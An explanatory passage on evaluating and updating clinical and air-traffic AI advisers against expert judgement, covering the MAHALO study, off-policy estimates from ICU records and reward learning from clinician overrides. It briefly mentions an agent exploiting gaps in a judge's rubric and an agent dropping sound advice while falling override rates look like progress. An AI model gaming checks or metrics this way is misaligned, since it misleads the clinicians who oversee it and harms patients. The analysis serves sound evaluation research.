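MAHALO, the European successor to MUFASA, tested whether air traffic controllers prefer advice based on their own decisions. Accounts differ on how many took part. The main account, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues), reports 34 participants and analyses 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 36 in the text and 35 in the abstract.

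Each controller first solved 36 conflicts between pairs of aircraft, in six scenarios repeated six times each. The researchers used these solutions to prepare two kinds of advice. Personalised advice followed the controller's own pattern, and group-average advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions. The researchers also tested optimised advice from a reinforcement learning agent, which used no controller data and was trained to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

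Four to six weeks later, the controllers handled two of the scenarios again, nine times each. The runs covered every combination of the three kinds of advice and three displays, which gave increasing detail about the distance the advice was meant to keep between the aircraft. Controllers could accept the advice or change it, and in Sweden they could also reject it. They then rated how much they agreed with it.

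| Country | Agreement in scenario A | Agreement in scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Optimised advice rated above the other two | No overall difference, but ratings depended on the display |
| Sweden | Personalised and optimised advice rated above group-average | Personalised and group-average advice rated above optimised |

Personalised advice did better than optimised advice in only one of the four comparisons, and worse in another. In Italy's scenario A, controllers changed the planned distance between aircraft by an average of 1.62 nautical miles when the advice was personalised and 0.54 when it was optimised. If the personalised advice had captured their preferences, they should have corrected it the least.

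The most likely reason is a lack of data. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each controller, but the networks performed too poorly, so they built the personal models from patterns in six solutions per scenario. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, the direction of the turn or the distance they left, and an agent cannot precisely imitate a preference that the controller applies inconsistently. MUFASA similarly found that controllers sometimes rejected their own solutions.

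The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy, the target distance was 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles, and the advice appeared 20 seconds into the run. In Sweden, the target was about 10.5 nautical miles, and the advice appeared after more than 90 seconds. The results therefore don't show how controllers respond to optimised advice in general. Controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimised target mostly responded better to the advice, though not in every comparison.

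More detailed displays did not make controllers more likely to accept advice overall. When the display stated the planned distance, controllers who preferred a different one could see the mismatch and tended to change the advice. One purpose of an explanation is to help experts notice advice they disagree with, but a developer who measures only acceptance would count this as a failure.

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but these mixed results do not support a claim that strong. The study used two scenarios, seven measures and many statistical tests, so some differences could be due to chance. It measured how controllers responded, not whether personalised advice made traffic safer. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend checking personalised systems against performance targets and advise against systems that only mimic the controller.

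### Measuring outcomes separately

An agent can score well on agreement with experts and badly on outcomes, or the reverse. If a whole panel gives too much fluid, an agent that agrees with it will harm patients. An agent that gives less may do better for patients but score worse on agreement. Falcon shows the reverse problem. No aircraft came too close, but experts saw risks that could have caused an accident on another day. If the developer combines agreement and outcomes in a single score, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

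Measuring patient outcomes takes far more data than measuring agreement with experts. If an agent reduced deaths from 20% to 18%, a randomised trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers therefore try to estimate outcomes from past records before running a trial.

#### Why past records give unreliable estimates

A common method gives more weight to stays in which doctors happened to do what the agent would have done. For a policy $\pi$, the estimate is

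$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)G_i$$

where $G_i$ is the total reward in stay $i$, and the product is the weight of that stay. Suppose the agent always has one definite recommendation, and doctors chose the same treatment 90% of the time at each of ten hourly decisions. The doctors' actions then match the agent's throughout about 35% of stays, so 10,000 records contain roughly 3,500 useful ones.

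If doctors chose the agent's treatment half the time, the chance of ten matches in a row is 1 in 1,024, so the same 10,000 records contain about ten useful stays. One more death among them would raise the estimated death rate by about ten points. If doctors never chose the agent's treatment, the records contain no direct evidence about it. The estimate is therefore least reliable where the agent departs most from past practice, which is where it could do the most good or harm.

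More records would reduce the random error but not the bias that arises when sicker patients get more drugs and the charts don't record how sick they looked. Predicting outcomes with a transition model makes the estimate less variable, but the model has the same weakness with rare treatments as it does in IRL.

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni et al., 2024) shows how easily a promising estimate can fail. The researchers trained 69,120 models on 1,118 Dutch intensive-care admissions to choose ventilator settings for patients with Covid-19. Each model produced two policies, one unrestricted and one limited to small changes from the current settings. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in estimates based on past records.

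The reward combined short-term measures of breathing with long-term results such as survival and length of stay. When the researchers changed the balance between these parts and estimated the results again, 44% of the promising policies no longer did well. One policy that passed both rounds still had an unexplained bias against a particular combination of pressure and oxygen. The researchers conclude that such estimates are not enough without clinical inspection. The second round was also an easier test than a new set of patients would have been, because it changed the reward but used the same records.

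These estimates are more useful for rejecting a policy than for approving one. A developer should publish the number of stays that effectively support each estimate and the result under other reasonable rewards. An agent that passes can then run silently alongside normal care, so doctors can examine where it disagrees with them before it influences any treatment. Only a controlled trial can show whether patients do better with its advice.

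### Choosing the next check

A test result often has several possible causes, and each calls for a different correction.

| Observed pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is high overall but low on dangerous cases. | Training included few such cases, or the reward is wrong about rare treatments. | Collect at least 60 dangerous cases and ask experts what the agent missed. |
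| The agent matches the training panel but not new experts. | It learned local habits, or the new experts work under different conditions. | Have both panels judge the same charts, with staffing and equipment stated. |
| The agent matches experts better than they match one another. | It makes fewer slips, but may share the experts' mistakes. | Test it on cases where trials or later evidence established the right answer. |
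| A judge model approves answers that experts reject. | The judge is too lenient, or the agent exploits gaps in the rubric. | Have experts mark a blind sample by criterion, then compare whole answers without the rubric. |
| Agreement hardly falls when most of the chart is missing. | The cases are too easy, or the question gives away the answer. | Add pairs of charts in which one later detail changes the right treatment. |
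| Experts reject the agent's decisions, but outcomes look good. | The agent found a better treatment, or took risks that have not yet caused harm. | Ask experts what harm they expect, and simulate the conditions that would cause it. |
| Experts approve the agent's decisions, but outcomes are poor. | The experts share a mistake, or the patients were sicker than the charts show. | Compare similar patients and seek evidence from outside the panel. |
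| Past records predict much better outcomes than doctors achieved. | Few stays match the agent's choices, or the charts omit why doctors chose them. | Count the matching stays and repeat the estimate with other rewards and another hospital's records. |

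## Learning from experts' overrides after deployment

Once an agent is in use, every recommendation produces a new record of expert judgement, because the doctor accepts, modifies or replaces it. Suppose the blood-pressure agent recommends a litre of fluid and the doctor gives half a litre. The developer learns that the advice was roughly right but that the doctor preferred a smaller volume. This feedback concerns a real patient, and the developer doesn't have to pay a panel of experts to provide it.

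Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose using these responses as training data for RLHF. They estimate that a clinician looking after 200 patients with chronic diseases would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so 50 clinicians could supply at least half a million responses in six months. These are rough operating estimates, but even a tenth as many responses would far exceed what most expert panels can provide.

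However, a doctor comparing two plans in a study only has to judge them. At the bedside, she may reject a plan she agrees with because no infusion pump is free, or accept one she doubts because she has six other patients.

### What override rates show

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from medication alerts, the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers considered between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate therefore doesn't show whether the alerts or the doctors were at fault.

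When doctors override alerts, the alerts themselves are sometimes clearly the problem. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. A system that learned from such overrides could drop many useless warnings.

The reasons doctors record for overrides are less helpful than they seem, because doctors don't always do what they say they will. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons in Poly and colleagues' review. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, clinicians carried out the action they had promised in less than two-thirds of the appropriate overrides.

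### Five causes of an override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause, because each cause needs a different correction. The examples here apply their categories to the blood-pressure agent.

| Cause | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The family has told the doctor about heart failure that the chart omits. | Add the information to the agent's input. |
| Clinical judgement | The doctor has the same facts as the agent and thinks fluids are better. | Update the reward model. |
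| Workflow | The doctor agrees with the advice but has no free infusion pump. | Leave the override out of the preference data. |
| Protocol | The unit requires a senior doctor's approval for the drug. | Give the agent the protocol as an input. |
| Capability | The doctor has never started this drug without supervision. | Offer support, and give the override little weight in the reward. |

Real overrides are harder to sort. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud as they treated four past sepsis patients on screen. They saw advice from a version of the AI Clinician in three of the cases. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted some part of it every time. Three either followed it completely or made their own decision. The largest group, of 12, negotiated by taking one part of the advice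 and changing or delaying another.

One clinician didn't object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and start the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids failed. A chart for that hour would show the recommendation as rejected. Eleven participants wanted bedside information the agent lacked, such as an ultrasound scan, which fits the first category. Another clinician complained that 75 mL of fluid over four hours was like "sprinkling water". That dose came from how the AI Clinician's designers had grouped past doses. None of the five corrections would fix this, because the agent needs a better list of actions to choose from.

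Modifications can also be misleading. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians edited nearly all the replies to patients language models drafted for them. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so clinicians may have made some edits to shorten the drafts rather than to change the medical advice.

### Suppression bias

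The fifth category matters most to Singh and colleagues. Their main example is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. The agent recommends starting it, but 35 of 50 primary-care doctors refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. The Bradley–Terry model, with choice consistency set to 1, gives the recommendation a reward relative to referral of

$$\ln\frac{15}{35}\approx-0.85$$

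and the agent would learn to stop recommending the drug. Suppose, though, that 30 of the 35 overrides came from doctors who had no objection to the drug but had never started it themselves. Without those 30, the count is 15 to 5 and the relative reward is $\ln 3\approx1.10$. Singh and colleagues call the first result suppression bias: the agent drops sound advice because many of its users lack the skill or confidence to follow it.

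The agent may then never get the feedback needed to correct its mistake, because once it stops recommending the drug, nobody can accept or override the recommendation. The override rate also falls, which looks like progress.

Developers have already built systems that could go wrong in this way. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a program that hides reminders about shingles vaccination when it predicts that clinicians are unlikely to accept them. In a six-week pilot it cut these reminders by 42.2%, with only a limited loss of vaccine orders. This helps clinicians who are tired of alerts. But if clinicians tended to neglect the vaccine in one group of patients, the program could learn to hide the reminders for those patients.

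#### Making choice consistency depend on skill

To prevent suppression bias, Singh and colleagues let choice consistency rise with skill:

$$\beta(\kappa)=\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ is a doctor's skill in one area of treatment, from 0 to 1, and both $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are positive. $\beta(\kappa)$ also weights each response when the reward is fitted, so answers from skilled doctors count for more.

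This weighting may be too weak to rescue the drug. Suppose the 30 unpractised doctors have a skill of 0.2, the value Singh and colleagues use for low skill, and the other 20 have a skill of 1. The weighted estimate is

$$\ln\frac{15(\beta_0+\beta_1)}{5(\beta_0+\beta_1)+30(\beta_0+0.2\beta_1)}$$

If $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are equal, the estimate is −0.43 and the agent still drops the drug. The recommendation scores higher only if $\beta_1$ is more than five times $\beta_0$. Even with $\beta_0$ close to zero, the estimate stays below 0.31, whereas removing the 30 overrides would give 1.10.

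The formula also describes unskilled doctors wrongly. Lower choice consistency makes a person's choices more random, which can push acceptance of a sound recommendation down towards 50% but never below it. Yet Singh and colleagues' own illustration has experienced doctors overriding the advice 15% of the time and early-career nurse practitioners 80% of the time. The nurse practitioners are not guessing. They consistently prefer the option that feels safer to them, and a model could represent this with a separate term for reluctance, $h$:

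$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(\text{advice})-r(\text{alternative})]-h\big)$$

If $\beta=1$ and experienced doctors have no reluctance, their responses imply a reward gap of $\ln(85/15)\approx1.73$. With the same gap, $h$ must be about 3.12 to fit the nurse practitioners' responses.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) let choice consistency vary with both the teacher and the question, although Singh and colleagues believe their later work is the first to separate competence from preference in reward learning. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulations, sending each question to the most reliable of four artificial teachers raised a walking robot's score from 259 to 890. They gave the program each teacher's true consistency, which no hospital would know. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) adds that the most consistent teacher is not always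 the most informative, because how often a teacher makes mistakes reveals how much better one option is than the other.

Employees of the company Altitude wrote *Learning from Disagreement* and developed its framework while running such a system in clinics. The paper describes validation as under way but reports no results, so the case for the method rests on its reasoning.

### Explaining away a justified objection

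Nobody directly observes why a doctor overrides a recommendation, so Singh and colleagues would infer the cause from the treatment she chose instead, her past overrides, what her skilled colleagues did, and any reason she gave. They estimate her skill from how well the current reward model predicts her responses. A doctor who often disagrees with the model therefore gets a lower skill score and has less influence on the next version, even if she is right.

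Suppose the 30 doctors in the example work in clinics with frailer patients, for whom the drug is riskier, and the charts do not record frailty. Their overrides are then due to missing context. If the program labels them as lack of skill, the estimate still moves from −0.85 to 1.10, without any new evidence that the drug is safe for those patients. The reluctance term has the same weakness, since a large enough $h$ can account for any objection. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too, because a developer who is free to choose the expert's failings can make almost any reward fit the expert's behaviour.

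Some evidence suggests that less experienced doctors override more alerts. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, residents overrode 64% of their alerts, fellows 61% and faculty 56%. The direction fits the framework, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 15% and 80%. Seniority is also a poor measure of practice with a particular drug.

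As an outside check, Singh and colleagues propose rejecting a reward model if the actions it scores highly are associated with worse patient outcomes. They acknowledge that this requires careful causal analysis, and that clinics lose track of some outcomes when patients change insurer or go elsewhere for care. They also warn that if skilled doctors share a bad habit, giving those doctors more weight will amplify it.

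For a more direct test, the developer could give a random half of the 30 doctors the support that the framework already recommends for those with little practice, such as a dosing schedule and a list of safety checks. If inexperience caused the overrides, these doctors should start accepting the advice. If patients' frailty caused them, the doctors should keep rejecting the advice for their frail patients.

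### Payment incentives

How a clinic is paid can also affect what its doctors do. Under fee-for-service, where a clinic earns money for each visit or procedure, referring a heart-failure patient brings in more than starting a drug. Singh and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on the payment contract as well as on the patient and the action. They think payment acts slowly, by shaping which services an organisation builds and which skills its doctors acquire, rather than through doctors checking each patient's insurance before deciding. This makes the effects of payment and skill hard to separate within a single organisation.

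They argue that the best data come from contracts that pay when a patient reaches a health target, such as controlled blood pressure. Their clearest example is ACCESS, a payment model from the US agency that runs Medicare. Such contracts remove the reward for unnecessary visits, but they also give clinics a reason to neglect harms that the target leaves out, and doctors' overrides could reflect that neglect.

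Including the contract in the reward could also lead the agent to recommend different treatments for identical patients depending on who pays. To avoid this, a developer can use the contract to help explain past overrides but leave it out when scoring treatments for new patients.

### When experts accept almost everything

An agent can also infer too much when an expert accepts its recommendation. Singh and colleagues describe an early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought. Suppose she accepts 96% of sound recommendations and 94% of unsound ones. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that a recommendation is sound by only $96/94\approx1.02$. If a colleague accepts 85% of sound recommendations and 30% of unsound ones, that colleague's acceptance multiplies the odds by about 2.8.

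The framework could give more influence to the wrong clinician of the two. The agent recommends whatever its reward model scores highest, so the model predicts acceptance. A clinician who accepts almost everything is therefore the easiest to predict, and the framework's rule would rate her as highly skilled. Singh and colleagues recognise that uncritical acceptance biases early updates and suggest watching for clinicians whose responses hardly vary, but the outcome data that would reveal the problem take months to arrive.

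Experimental results differ on how often people accept AI suggestions uncritically. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had been correct, which encouraged the readers to trust the rest.

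*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect in pathology. Experts recorded their own judgement first, then made 560 assessments with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side in 67 of them, correcting 29 errors and abandoning 38 correct judgements. Those 38 are about 7% of all the assessments. Because the total includes cases where the advice was right, the 7% understates how often wrong advice misled the experts. A developer who saw only the final answers would have counted all 67 as agreement with the AI.

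Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect advice on six difficult cases. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, but would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed it. Rewarding an agent for acceptance would have counted many of those improvements as failures. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason against using trust, reliance or acceptance as the measure of success.

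### How advice changes later judgements

Once a doctor has seen the agent's answer, even a careful doctor's own answer is no longer independent of it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which physicians prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor and then saw an AI's suggestion. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%).

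Experts who see the agent's advice may not move all the way to its answer. In the 2023 sepsis study, doctors fully agreed with the AI in 33% of decisions without advice and 42% with it, while their agreement with the senior doctors' usual choice was 63% without advice and 50% with it. These differences were not statistically significant. With advice, 36 decisions differed from the senior doctors' usual choice, and only six of those fully matched the AI. If the differences are real, advice sometimes leads doctors to a third option, and a developer can't remove its influence just by giving less weight to decisions that agree with the agent.

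A simple case shows how the error enters the reward. Suppose doctors working alone would split evenly between fluids and a vasopressor for a certain chart, so the true gap is zero. The agent recommends the vasopressor, and 30% of doctors follow whatever it recommends. The share choosing the vasopressor becomes

$$0.30+0.70\times0.50=0.65$$

and the fitted gap is $\ln(0.65/0.35)\approx0.62$ in the drug's favour. If the next version presents its advice more confidently and half of the doctors now follow it, the share rises to 75% and the gap to 1.10. Had the first version happened to recommend fluids, the same doctors would have produced equally strong evidence for fluids. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found the general pattern in image and language tasks, where retraining a model on data that its own outputs had influenced could amplify its biases.

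When both treatments are acceptable, the developer can measure this effect by randomising which one the agent recommends. In the example, 65% of doctors would choose the vasopressor when the agent recommended it and 35% when it recommended fluids. The 30-point difference is the share of doctors who choose whichever treatment the agent recommends.

Correcting for the average acceptance rate is not enough. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers a similar correction and points out that clinicians' willingness to follow advice probably depends on unrecorded facts about the patient.

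### A safer way to update the agent

The developer should freeze the agent while collecting doctors' responses, and record which version each doctor saw. On a random sample of cases, doctors should enter their own choice before seeing the agent's advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that reviewers can count harmful changes as well as helpful ones.

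When a doctor overrides the advice, they can choose the reason from a short menu. The menu needs to include the five causes, plus "wrong dose or timing" and "not sure". Busy doctors will click whatever is quickest, so someone should interview a few of them each month and check whether they did what they said they would do.

Some patients should receive care without the agent's advice. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses risk scores to explain why. If a score predicts that a patient is about to get worse and doctors prevent it, a model retrained on the result learns that such patients were safe. The paper proposes withholding the score from a random group to show what happens without it. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) adds that patients whose doctors saw the score but did nothing cannot replace this group.

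The group treated without the agent's advice should be no larger than it must be to give useful information, because its members lose any benefit of the advice. About 400 independent decisions would be enough to estimate the share of doctors choosing a treatment to within 5 percentage points. For the blood-pressure agent, the hospital should randomise whole stays rather than single decisions, because advice at 2 p.m. affects the patient's condition at 3 p.m. Decisions within a stay resemble one another, so the hospital would need more than 400 of them. Doctors may also carry habits learned from the agent over to patients treated without it, so a comparison unit that has never used the agent would be valuable. An ethics committee should approve the arrangement, and the usual emergency alarms should stay on for every patient.

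Before fitting a new reward, the developer groups the overrides by treatment, type of patient and type of doctor. People need to review the groups where experienced and inexperienced doctors disagree, and those where the advice changes depending on whether the program attributes overrides to judgement or skill. A panel from outside the hospital can judge a sample of charts from these groups without seeing the agent's advice or the doctor's seniority. The developer should leave the reward for each of these groups unchanged until the panel has decided.

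The new version then goes through the same blind tests as the first, on charts not used in the update. The developer should also list every recommendation the old version made often and the new one rarely makes, and have experts judge those cases separately, since nobody can override advice the agent no longer gives.
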